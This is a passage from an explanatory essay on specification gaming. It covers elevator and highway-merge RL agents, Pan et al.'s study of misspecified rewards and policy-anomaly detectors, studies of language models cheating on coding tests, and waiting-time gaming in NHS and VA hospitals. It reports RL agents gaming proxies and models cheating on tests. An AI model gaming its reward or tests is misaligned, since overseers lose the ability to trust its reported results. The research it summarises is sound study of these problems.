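The elevator task in *Gym4ReaL* closes the loophole in its stated goal by subtracting one point per second for each person waiting or riding. The penalty still doesn't count everyone who wants an elevator, because the queue on each of the four upper floors holds only three people, and anyone who arrives when it is full takes the stairs.

Suppose one person arrives every 20 seconds on each of these floors and the elevator never moves. The queues fill up in about a minute. Over an hour, about 720 people arrive and about 708 of them walk down. The agent loses 12 points a second for the people still waiting, or at most 43,200 points in the hour. If everyone had stayed, it would have lost about 1.3 million points, 30 times as much.

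An idle elevator still scores worse than a working one in moderate traffic, because the working one keeps the queues shorter. In extremely heavy traffic, the idle elevator could score better. If every queue refilled the moment it emptied, an idle elevator would lose 12 points a second and one carrying four people would lose 16, because the penalty counts riders as well as the people who replace them in the queues.

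The bonus for each delivered passenger would then be the only reason to move. A ride down from the top floor takes 8 seconds, so the bonus would have to be more than about 8 points per passenger to make the trip worthwhile. *Gym4ReaL* describes the bonus as not strictly necessary, which is true only if the elevator can roughly keep up with demand. It uses arrival rates meant to stay within the elevator's capacity, so its agents probably never faced this case.

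### When the simulation stops

Designers use traffic simulators to decide how many elevators a new building needs. When a run ends, some passengers are usually still on a landing or in a car, and the program has to include them in its averages or leave them out. Barney's *Can Lift Traffic Simulators be Verifiable, Transparent, Repeatable and Reproducible?* lists this choice among the settings that the designer generally doesn't know.

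Barney asked specialists to simulate the same office building from the same brief and received six sets of results. The average wait for the upper group of floors in the morning rush ranged from 6.8 to 34 seconds, and the brief required 30. Even the four sets produced with the same software ranged from 6.8 to 16.5 seconds. Many other settings could also have differed, so unfinished journeys may explain little of the spread.

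The usual remedy is to discard the start and end of the run. According to Elevate's *I have run the same simulation for 5 minutes, 15 minutes*, a help page for a commercial simulator, the international standard recommends simulating two hours and leaving out the first 15 minutes and the last 5. Cars start the run empty at the home floor, so the first passengers have unusually short waits. Cutting the last five minutes removes most of the unfinished waits if people normally wait much less than that.

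That condition fails when a building is overloaded. Suppose 16 people a minute arrive in a lobby and the elevators can take only 15, in order of arrival. After an hour, 900 people have boarded with an average wait of about 113 seconds, and 60 are still in the lobby. Counting the full waits of those 60 would raise the average only to 120 seconds. Running the simulation for two hours would double the average, because the queue keeps growing. By then people are waiting more than seven minutes, so cutting the last five minutes no longer removes all the unfinished waits.

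In this example, the length of the run matters far more than the treatment of the people left over, because the elevators take everyone in turn. That treatment would matter more if the controller could choose whom to leave behind, as Schedule C showed. In either case, a designer should check that the queue has stopped growing before trusting an average wait.

A small change in demand can overload a building. In *The Application of Simulation to Traffic Design and Dispatcher Testing*, Peters simulated five elevators in the morning rush. The average wait was 20.6 seconds when 14% of the building's population arrived every five minutes, 38.9 seconds at 15%, and 85.8 seconds at 16%. Meanwhile the interval, the average time between departures from the entrance floor and a traditional measure of service, rose only from 33.3 to 34.3 seconds. Full cars were leaving as regularly as before, but people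 had to let several go before they could get into one.

In *Lift Traffic Design*, Sorsa describes an even sharper change, in which the average wait for six elevators rose from 15.1 seconds to 180.3 seconds when the capacity of each car was cut from 20 people to 16. The same number of people arrived in both cases, but with the smaller cars the lobby queue grew without limit. The standard calculation, which uses average round trips, implied that the smaller cars could handle the traffic.

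The interval can also mislead in buildings with destination control, where passengers enter their floor in the lobby and the system tells them which car to take. Peters notes that some early presentations of these systems reported excellent intervals. But passengers may have to let two or three cars leave before their assigned car arrives, so frequent departures no longer mean short waits.

Even the average wait depends on when timing stops. Elevate's *Average waiting time and time to destination* defines the wait as ending when the responding car's doors begin to open. The time people spend filing in counts as transit time instead, so a designer who looks at both figures, or at their sum, will see it.

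These details matter commercially because a company bidding for a contract has a reason to report a short average wait. Barney expects clients to favour the lower figures, other things being equal. Barney also warns that an official benchmark might lead developers to tune their simulators to pass it, but reports no case of this. Elevate's *Company X has given me simulation/traffic analysis results which show better performance* says the developer's staff repeatedly find that real elevators perform worse than the simulations prepared to sell them. The developer gives no figures and has its own product to defend.

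### Mirrors by the elevator

An anecdote in Hamdy Taha's textbook *Operations Research: An Introduction* raises a more basic question about what to minimise. People in an office building were complaining about the wait for the elevators. Analysts had full-length mirrors put up by the elevator entrances, and the complaints disappeared because people were occupied with looking at themselves and each other. Like the story of the elevator scheduler, this one is usually told without a named building or measurements, so it is best treated as an illustration.

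The mirrors did not make the elevators any faster. If the owner wanted people to get to their desks sooner, the mirrors reduced complaints without solving the problem, just as the motionless elevator reduces the average wait without taking anyone anywhere. But if the owner wanted people to stop being annoyed, the mirrors were a cheap and complete solution, and waiting time was only a proxy for annoyance. Complaints fall to zero in both cases, so their number can't show which the owner wanted.

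## A traffic controller that keeps cars off the road

In a simulator, researchers can choose the intended goal and measure it separately from the proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with a simulated highway in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Their test is the controlled experiment closest to the elevator story. They wanted short commutes but rewarded the controller for the average speed of the cars. Small controllers let cars merge from the on-ramp, but larger ones raised the average speed by stopping cars on the ramp, leaving the people in them stuck.

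### Holding cars on the ramp

Most cars in the simulation follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The learning agent drives the rest. It receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it controls only its own cars' acceleration.

Faster traffic usually gets people home sooner, so the proxy seems reasonable. But a merging car forces highway drivers and those behind them to brake. If the agent stops its car on the ramp, the highway traffic keeps moving. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed, but highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, so the average still rises. A car that has stood still for ten minutes lowers the average no more than one that has just stopped, so the agent never has a reason to let it go, even as its commute gets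 longer.

As a made-up example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 travel at 20 metres per second. If they wait on the ramp, the highway cars travel at 25, and the average over all 22 is 500/22, or 22.7. If another car reaches the ramp every 18 seconds, six cars are waiting after 72 seconds and the average is 500/26, or 19.2, which is below the 20 that merging gives. But if the simulated ramp has room for only two cars, the rest never enter the simulation. The average then stays at 22.7 however many more cars arrive, much as the elevator's average excludes people who never board.

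However, blocking the ramp can increase total commute time. It saves each highway driver 10 seconds over one kilometre. If ten highway cars pass for every car that arrives on the ramp, their drivers save 100 seconds altogether, so holding each ramp car for longer than that increases the total.

### A score already in use

Pan and colleagues chose average speed as their proxy, but other researchers had already used it in earnest to score a set of traffic benchmarks. Those benchmarks were built with Flow, the software that Pan and colleagues also used. A Robohub post about the benchmarks describes the merge problem as a shockwave that lowers the system's average speed.

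Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, showed that a learning agent could exploit this score. In their merge simulation, 2,000 cars an hour try to enter the highway and 200 try to enter the ramp. The agent drives a tenth of the highway cars and none of the ramp cars. The researchers trained the agent with three rewards and compared the results with ordinary human driving.

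| Reward | Average speed | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 7.27 m/s | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Average speed | 19.34 m/s | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Original benchmark reward | 18.95 m/s | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Number of cars leaving | 16.21 m/s | 1,865 | 1,804 |

With the agent that maximised average speed, traffic moved more than twice as fast as with human drivers, but 11% fewer cars got through. A car can slow down just after it enters and block the cars behind it from entering until the road ahead has cleared. The simulator records no speed for the cars waiting outside, so they don't lower the average. About 800 of the 2,200 cars that tried to enter each hour never got in. Cui and colleagues recommend scoring the agent on the number of cars that leave, because keeping cars out eventually lowers that number.

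The original benchmark reward also depends on speed, but it did much better. It compares each car's speed with a target and penalises following too closely. Training with this reward improved all three measures over human driving, so a reward based on speed doesn't always lead the agent to keep cars out.

Rewarding average speed caused a different problem when Cui and colleagues trained each car to act on its own. A car earned the reward at every step until it left the road, so it could collect more by staying. Traffic slowed to 1.54 m/s, and only 271 cars an hour got through. The researchers think the learning process got stuck on a poor solution. When they added a bonus for leaving, throughput rose to 1,745 cars an hour.

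### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues studied several cases besides the merge. Their traffic simulations also included a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In a COVID simulation based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent receives test results each day and tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions. In a diabetes simulation, it sets a patient's insulin dose every five minutes. The last environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

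They wrote nine flawed rewards of three types for these four environments. A misweighted reward includes the right things but gives one of them too little weight. A reward with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A reward with an error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area, for example by including only the speed of cars near the merge. The table shows whether the true reward, the score for the intended goal, fell as the agents became more capable, and whether it fell suddenly.

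| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Type | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
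| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell in three of the four cases with ontological errors, but in only one of the four with misweighted rewards. This fits the idea that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighting the right things badly, but nine cases are too few to establish it.

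Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. A larger network can represent more complicated policies but doesn't always learn better ones, so they also tried three other changes.

The clearest result came from longer training in Riverraid, where the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless, apparently because the table covers only changes in network size.

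In the traffic simulation, the researchers rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy score roughly the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, they gave the agent better information by testing more people at random. This had no clear effect on the proxy and tended to lower the true reward slightly. These two results are weaker evidence of gaming, since the agents did worse on the goal without gaining much on the proxy.

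### Sudden changes in behaviour

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, after the physics term for sudden changes such as water freezing. The smaller networks merged their cars into traffic and slowed the other drivers slightly, while the larger ones stopped merging. Anyone who tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would not have predicted the drop.

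The large COVID networks imposed restrictions earlier than the small ones, before many people were in intensive care, and so kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness are politically damaging, and the proxy left that damage out. Some readers might prefer the large networks' policy.

The diabetes case is even more open to dispute. The larger networks reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later reversed the roles in *Correlated Proxies*, with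 health as the true reward and a proxy that put more weight on saving money. Favouring health over savings, or savings over health, can therefore count as gaming, depending on which goal the researchers choose.

In Riverraid with the shooting penalty, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks did better on both. More skilful agents shot less but survived longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on. The plane survived without moving and earned a high proxy reward, much as the motionless elevator did.

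Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were bad measures from the start. They took agents from early and late in training and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs each. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even where the agents gamed the proxy. The exception was average speed at the merge, which had a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, found a positive one when the controlled cars drove like people. The results can differ because the correlation depends on who is driving. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a designer could learn little from ordinary traffic data about what happens when somebody does.

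Pan and colleagues wrote the rewards to study failures, so five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often flawed rewards go wrong. Flaws in rewards are certainly common, though. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found problems in nearly all of them, but these checks don't show how many of the flaws an agent would exploit.

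### Looking for bad policies without the true reward

A city might know the average speed of its traffic but not everyone's commute time. Pan and colleagues therefore set a task in which a program has to detect harmful policies without seeing the true reward. The program can compare each policy with a trusted one that people have checked and found acceptable. For the average-speed case at the merge, the trusted policy was a network with only four hidden units, too small to have learned to block the ramp.

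As the unknown policy drives, each of their three detectors regularly calculates how likely each policy would be to take each action in the current situation. It measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, then takes either the average distance over the run or the range from smallest to largest. A large result suggests that the unknown policy is behaving abnormally.

Pan and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen harmful policy a higher result than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Across five tasks the scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the average-speed case, the two detectors that averaged the distances scored 52.7% and 55.4%, while the one that used the range scored 71.4%. That case had seven harmful policies and 16 acceptable ones, or 112 pairs,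 so a detector scoring 52.7% got 59 pairs right, while guessing would get about 56. One of the three researchers labelled the policies from their true rewards, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, so a real monitor would face a harder task.

Comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy has two weaknesses. A better policy will also act differently, so an unusual action isn't necessarily bad. And small differences in action can add up. In Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the normal pattern of doses, yet the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

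Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often two policies reach each situation, and they do this during training. They start with a base policy, here one that drives like a person, and choose the new policy π that maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base).

J_proxy is the expected return on the proxy, as before. μ is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. χ² is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the combinations the new policy visits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If human-like drivers spend a thousandth of their time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends half, the ratio for being stopped there is 500 and χ² is about 250. A modest change in speed would lead to a far smaller penalty.

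In the traffic simulation, the human-like policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on average speed alone gave −57,380, about 25 times as bad. Adding the penalty gave −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. That is a good result for a controller trained on average speed, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best of several values of λ, which a designer who couldn't measure that reward couldn't do.

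Staying close to familiar behaviour also rules out some real improvements. In the COVID simulation, training on the true reward raised it from −12.26 to −2.65, while training with the best version of the penalty raised it only to −10.24. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tests another method on a version of the same highway merge.

### Whether stronger optimisers game more

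Pan and colleagues expected gaming to worsen as models grew, unless someone found a way to prevent it. Their networks were tiny by today's standards. More recent experiments use language models with billions of parameters, and their results depend heavily on what makes one optimiser stronger than another.

More training on a flawed reward seems to increase gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models cheated on a set of programming problems before and after training on a different task that rewarded cheating. One coding model's rate rose from 4% to 41%. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one developed mainly through reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, and the other did so in 0.6%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not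 explain the whole gap.

Evidence on model size is mixed. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a cheating rate of 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45% to 50% for models with 7 or 8 billion. This resembles the jump in the merge experiment, but how sudden the change was is unknown because there are no results for sizes in between.

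Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones, using a crude reward that strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model then judged the answers, and classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking, but only 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. The judge still rated more than half of the largest model's answers worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

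Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms on a reward that gave a positive score to one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. Among the smallest models, the algorithm that raised the reward most slowly also produced the least gaming. A stronger optimiser, in the sense of one that raises the proxy faster, can therefore do more damage with a model of the same size.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies differ in whether an honest solution can earn full marks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that only a cheat could pass. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a correct program passes every test, and stronger models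 had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Ordinary bugs also contribute to this gap, and stronger models make fewer of them, so the smaller gap may overstate how much gaming declined.

Difficulty matters for a similar reason. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as the tasks got harder, and Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions. A capable model may look honest only because it can solve the task honestly. Greater skill doesn't help in this way at the highway merge, because even a perfectly executed merge lowers the average speed. But this doesn't explain why Yao and colleagues' larger models gamed their crude reward less, since that reward also favoured the wrong behaviour.

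Developers' choices can also affect how often models cheat more than capability does. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

Later work has made some progress on the lack of warning that worried Pan and colleagues. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before a training run starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin, using patterns learned from earlier runs. Its predictions captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate and the order of the training prompts. *SimHack* presents the method mainly as a way to predict onset and compare the risks of training set-ups. The method would probably have been less useful at the highway merge, where the small networks showed no sign of blocking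 the ramp and so gave no pattern to learn from.

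## Hospitals that start the clock late

The highway controller raised the average speed of traffic by holding cars on the ramp. Some hospitals have similarly shortened their recorded waits by keeping patients somewhere else until the clock started. The optimiser here is an organisation working to a target, so investigators could ask the staff what they had done and why.

### Ambulances outside the door

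England's main target for accident and emergency (A&E) departments is that 95% of patients should leave the department within four hours of arriving, whether they go home, to a ward or to another hospital (NHS England, *Statistical commentary July 2026*, 2026).

In the early 2000s, managers had strong personal reasons to meet targets like this one. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system of the time "targets and terror". The government published a rating of zero to three stars for each National Health Service (NHS) trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or ambulances. The rating combined about 50 measures, and a few key targets counted most. Managers whose trusts did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

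Inspectors found that some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This would help meet the target only if the clock started when the crew handed the patient over. Suppose an ambulance arrives at 6 pm, the crew hands the patient over at 8 pm and the patient leaves the department at 11.50 pm. The visit took 5 hours 50 minutes, but the hospital would record 3 hours 50 minutes and meet the target. The ambulance could not answer other calls for the two hours before handover. Bevan and Hood think such queues may have delayed help for seriously ill people, and cite a newspaper report of a death.

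Later rules closed most of this gap. Under NHS England and NHS Improvement's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2019), the clock starts at the handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever comes first. Holding patients outside therefore now gains a hospital 15 minutes at most, and the visit in the example would count as 5 hours 35 minutes.

Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours. Bevan and Hood describe staff turning trolleys into "beds" by moving them into hallways. Under the 2019 definitions, a trolley, bed or chair in a corridor does not end the wait, and a ward must have toilets, washing facilities, hot meals and no public thoroughfare. Like the extra conditions for stacking the Lego block, these requirements rule out a way of meeting the target without doing the intended task.

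The definitions still allow a visit to meet the target when the patient leaves untreated. The visit ends when staff notice that the patient has gone, so it meets the target if they notice within four hours. Similarly, an elevator passenger who takes the stairs stops adding to the queue.

The national percentage also combines consultant-led departments with places such as minor injury units. According to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, 72.5% of all A&E patients left within four hours in January 2026, but only 58.1% did so in consultant-led departments. A region could therefore raise its overall figure by opening another minor injury unit, even if its main hospital got no faster.

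Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association reported that hospitals had also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when the government measured performance. Patients who came during that period may well have had faster care, but the result was a poor guide to the speed of care during the rest of the year.

A strict limit also affects the order in which staff deal with people. A visit of exactly four hours meets the target, but one second more is a failure. A study of A&E visits found that more ended around the four-hour mark than at any other time. Bevan and Hood count this as gaming, although staff honestly trying to finish in time would also produce a peak. After four hours, staff have no reason under the target to hurry, because a five-hour visit counts the same as a fifteen-hour one.

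### Waiting for the decision to admit

NHS England separately counts patients who wait more than 12 hours for a bed. The clock starts when a clinician records the decision to admit the patient, or when treatment in A&E ends if that is later, rather than when the patient arrives.

A patient who arrives at noon and gets a bed at 7 am the next day has spent 19 hours in the department. If a doctor decides to admit the patient at 6 pm, the recorded wait is 13 hours and the patient appears in the count. Making that decision at 8 pm cuts the recorded wait to 11 hours, which keeps the patient out of the count.

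Nobody has to intend this. A department with too few doctors will make its decisions late, and if beds come free at the same times as before, the later decisions will shorten its recorded waits for a bed.

The NHS Confederation's *NHS waiting lists fall but patients facing record waits in A&Es* reports that 71,517 patients in January 2026 waited more than 12 hours after the decision to admit them, the most since those records began in August 2010. That month, 192,168 patients spent more than 12 hours in A&E, counted from when they arrived. Starting the clock later explains only part of the difference of about 120,000, because the larger count also includes people who went home without being admitted.

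These counts don't show whether anyone delayed a decision on purpose. NHS Providers reported 54,310 waits from the decision and 164,880 from arrival in October 2025. By January, the first count had risen by 32% and the second by 17%. If hospitals had relied more on late decisions as the winter got worse, the first count should have grown more slowly than the second. Its faster growth is only weak evidence against deliberate delay, because a winter shortage of beds mainly affects people who need one.

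Emergency doctors had campaigned for waits to be counted from arrival. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine argued in its *12 Hour Performance Briefing* (2022) that this count was simpler and would better show how serious long stays were. The standard NHS contract for 2022/23 adopted the change, and the published figures go back to February 2023. The older count, which starts at the decision to admit, continues alongside it. LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* gives 50,582 waits of more than 12 hours on the older count for September 2026, up from 44,951 in August.

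### The Phoenix waiting lists

In 2014 the Inspector General of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) investigated allegations that the VA hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, was hiding long waits for primary care.

A new patient's recorded wait began only when a scheduler created an appointment or added the patient to the official electronic waiting list. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) found about 1,400 veterans on the official list in April 2014, and more than 3,500 others who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the list.

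Most of these people were on what the investigators called unofficial lists. About 1,800 were in a computer report of newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment. Another 600 or so had telephoned, and staff had printed their details instead of booking them in. Some staff kept such printouts in their desks for days or weeks, and one scheduler collected them for two or three months.

The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), checked 226 completed first appointments from the 2013 financial year against the patients' files. The first two rows of the table come from that check. The other two compare the hospital director's claims with estimates in the final report.

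| Measure | Recorded or claimed | Found by investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of new patients | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |

At least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care at the hospital, for instance in its emergency department, so a wait of 115 days did not always mean 115 days without care. But the figure is also too low because, like the elevator's average, it leaves out unfinished waits. Everyone in the sample had eventually got an appointment. In late April 2014, the report of new enrolments listed 1,138 veterans who were still waiting, after an average of 200 days.

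For existing patients, the clock started on the date the patient wanted to be seen. Of 40 schedulers and supervisors, 30 told investigators that they based this date on the doctor's availability. A scheduler would find a free appointment, ask whether it suited the patient and leave the booking screen. The scheduler would then enter that appointment's date as the one the patient wanted, so the recorded wait was zero. In official data for the 2013 financial year, 66% of existing patients' primary care appointments had no wait.

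The hospital also tracked the number of days until a doctor's third free appointment. Private clinics often use this measure because a cancellation can make the first or second free slot misleadingly early. But the number also falls when schedulers leave requests unbooked. Between February and May 2013, the average for new patients fell from 111 days to 18. In the same period, the hospital began using the electronic waiting list for primary care, and schedulers held back requests instead of booking them. By August the average was about 12 days, and about 1,200 people were on the waiting list.

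Working through the list faster could make the hospital look worse, because its 14-day goal counted from the day a scheduler created the appointment. In February 2014 the head of primary care wrote in an email that the share of new patients who met the goal had dropped from 50% to 35% because the clerks had become more efficient at taking people off the list. The head of primary care had asked whether anyone had told clerks not to book more than 14 days ahead, and the answer was no. The likelier explanation, according to the same email, was that clerks were so far behind that they filled only the next 30 days or so. Poor management of the list could therefore make the figure look nearly as good as deliberate manipulation would.

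The closest parallel to an elevator with disconnected call buttons was in the urology department. In January 2014, with only two urologists and a nurse practitioner left, the hospital stopped its doctors from making new outpatient referrals to urology and closed 344 pending ones. This was meant to relieve the remaining staff, and the investigators did not present it as a way to improve a score, but the effect on patients was much the same. The investigators reviewed the cases of 115 patients. Of these, 68 never got a urology appointment, although some had moved elsewhere or no longer wanted one. The other 47 waited an average of 167 days.

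A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting for appointments. Investigators found 40 patients who had died while on the official list. They reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 cases of clinically significant delay, including six patients who had died. They could not conclusively attribute any of the deaths to the lack of timely care.

By August 2014 the VA Office of Inspector General had opened investigations at 93 sites and concluded that staff across the system, not only in Phoenix, commonly manipulated waiting times.

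### Evidence that targets cut real waits

Gaming was only part of what happened in England. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people came. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

Comparisons within the United Kingdom are more useful than a trend in one country, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. Bevan and Hood compared waiting lists for planned hospital admission in March 2003. England reported that almost no one on its list had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Carol Propper and colleagues also compared England with Scotland and concluded that the targets had cut real waits. Nicholas Timmins agrees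 that the approach worked and writes that English waits fell "sharply and steadily", in a passage quoted in an account of Bevan's research by LSE, the university where Bevan works.

A hospital can shorten its recorded waits by treating people sooner or by changing what it records, and a manager under pressure may do both. Surveys of A&E patients suggest that hospitals did both. In the 2002/03 survey, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in A&E, while official figures showed most trusts at 90%. Two years later the figures were 77% and 96%. Patients' memories are imperfect, but patients had no target to meet, and their answers suggest that care became faster but that far fewer people left within four hours than the official figures showed.

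The ambulance service had a similar mixture. Since 1996, its target had been to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. Once the target became a key part of trusts' star ratings, the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

Inspectors later found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Records at such trusts could have a sharp spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Altering times between eight and nine minutes probably would not explain a rise of 30 percentage points, because it could add only the calls that fell within that minute. But trusts also had some freedom over which calls to class as life-threatening, and the share they classed this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A trust could therefore have changed its score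 by reclassifying calls, even if its response times stayed the same.

Shortening one wait can also lengthen another. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. New patients really did get appointments sooner, and an auditor could have checked every date in the target figures without finding a false one. But staff recorded 25 patients who lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays, and this is probably an underestimate.

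Bevan and Hood conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that it is unclear how much of them was genuine because nobody systematically audited the data. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. If those trusts were typical, false records were too rare to explain all of England's lead over the other countries. The checks could not measure harm to patients whom the targets left out.

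### What the staff knew

Unlike the elevator scheduler, hospital staff knew what their targets were for, and some objected. In June 2013 an administrative assistant in Phoenix noticed a wall chart that gave the average wait for new patients as 36.8 days, although one veteran had been waiting more than 60. The assistant advised checking the method before the director reported the figures to anyone outside.

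Senior officials in the VA's health service already knew about many of the scheduling practices that investigators found in Phoenix in 2014. They had described them in a 2010 memorandum and told hospitals to eliminate them. Many schedulers had not completed their training, so some may have been following local habit, but others said they had changed dates because of pressure to meet the goals.

Some of the pressure was financial, because doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon their third available appointment was. The director received an award of $8,495 and a 1.5% pay rise after a self-assessment that included the claims about shorter waits. The VA withdrew both during the investigation and also removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

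People may also refuse to game a target even when gaming it would benefit them. Bevan and Hood give the example of St George's, a London trust that twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work before the government acted. An optimiser that responds only to its score would not do this. In the English studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations appeared to be gaming, so many managers may have seen a loophole and not used it.

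However, people can hide what they have done, whereas researchers who suspect a simulated traffic controller of gaming its measure can run it again under the same conditions and watch every car. In Phoenix, staff destroyed printouts after booking the patients in, because the pages held personal details, and the scheduling software's record of changes was partly switched off. Investigators interviewed staff and reviewed more than a million emails. Separate inquiries examined the alleged "secret" list, as described in VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), and alleged obstruction of the Inspector General's own audit.

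Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data, visiting hospitals at random and keeping some details of the measurement uncertain, as with speed cameras that may be switched off. These measures rely partly on managers' fear of being caught. Fear doesn't deter a search algorithm, so an inspection affects its behaviour only if someone uses the result to change the score, the training or the choice of which design to keep.

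## Evolved programs and creatures that met the test and missed the point

Many classic cases of specification gaming come from evolutionary search. Researchers cannot question an evolved program the way investigators questioned hospital staff, so they have to work out from its code or behaviour why it scored well.

### Why the stories went unpublished

Lehman and colleagues wanted a written record of stories that researchers had mostly passed on by word of mouth. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and made the contributors of each chosen story co-authors, so the people who ran the experiments vouch for the accounts. The March 2018 version of the collection has 32 stories, but the number varies between versions.

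They give several reasons why so few of these results had appeared in print. A creature that exploits a bug usually doesn't help answer the research question, so the researcher fixes the bug and reruns the experiment. By convention, the paper then describes the final experiment as if it had been the only one. Surprise is also a personal experience, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper.

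First-hand accounts are much better evidence than the tank legend. But like the entries in Krakovna's list, they can't show how common the problem is, because Lehman and colleagues deliberately picked the "greatest hits". Lehman and colleagues believe that selecting for something other than what the researcher intended is probably the most common surprise in the field, and they suggest a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised.

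### The sorting program that returned nothing

The GenProg system tries to repair faulty programs by evolving them. A user supplies the program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. GenProg makes many copies with small random changes and scores each copy by the number of tests it passes. Copies with higher scores get more offspring, and the search succeeds when a copy passes every test.

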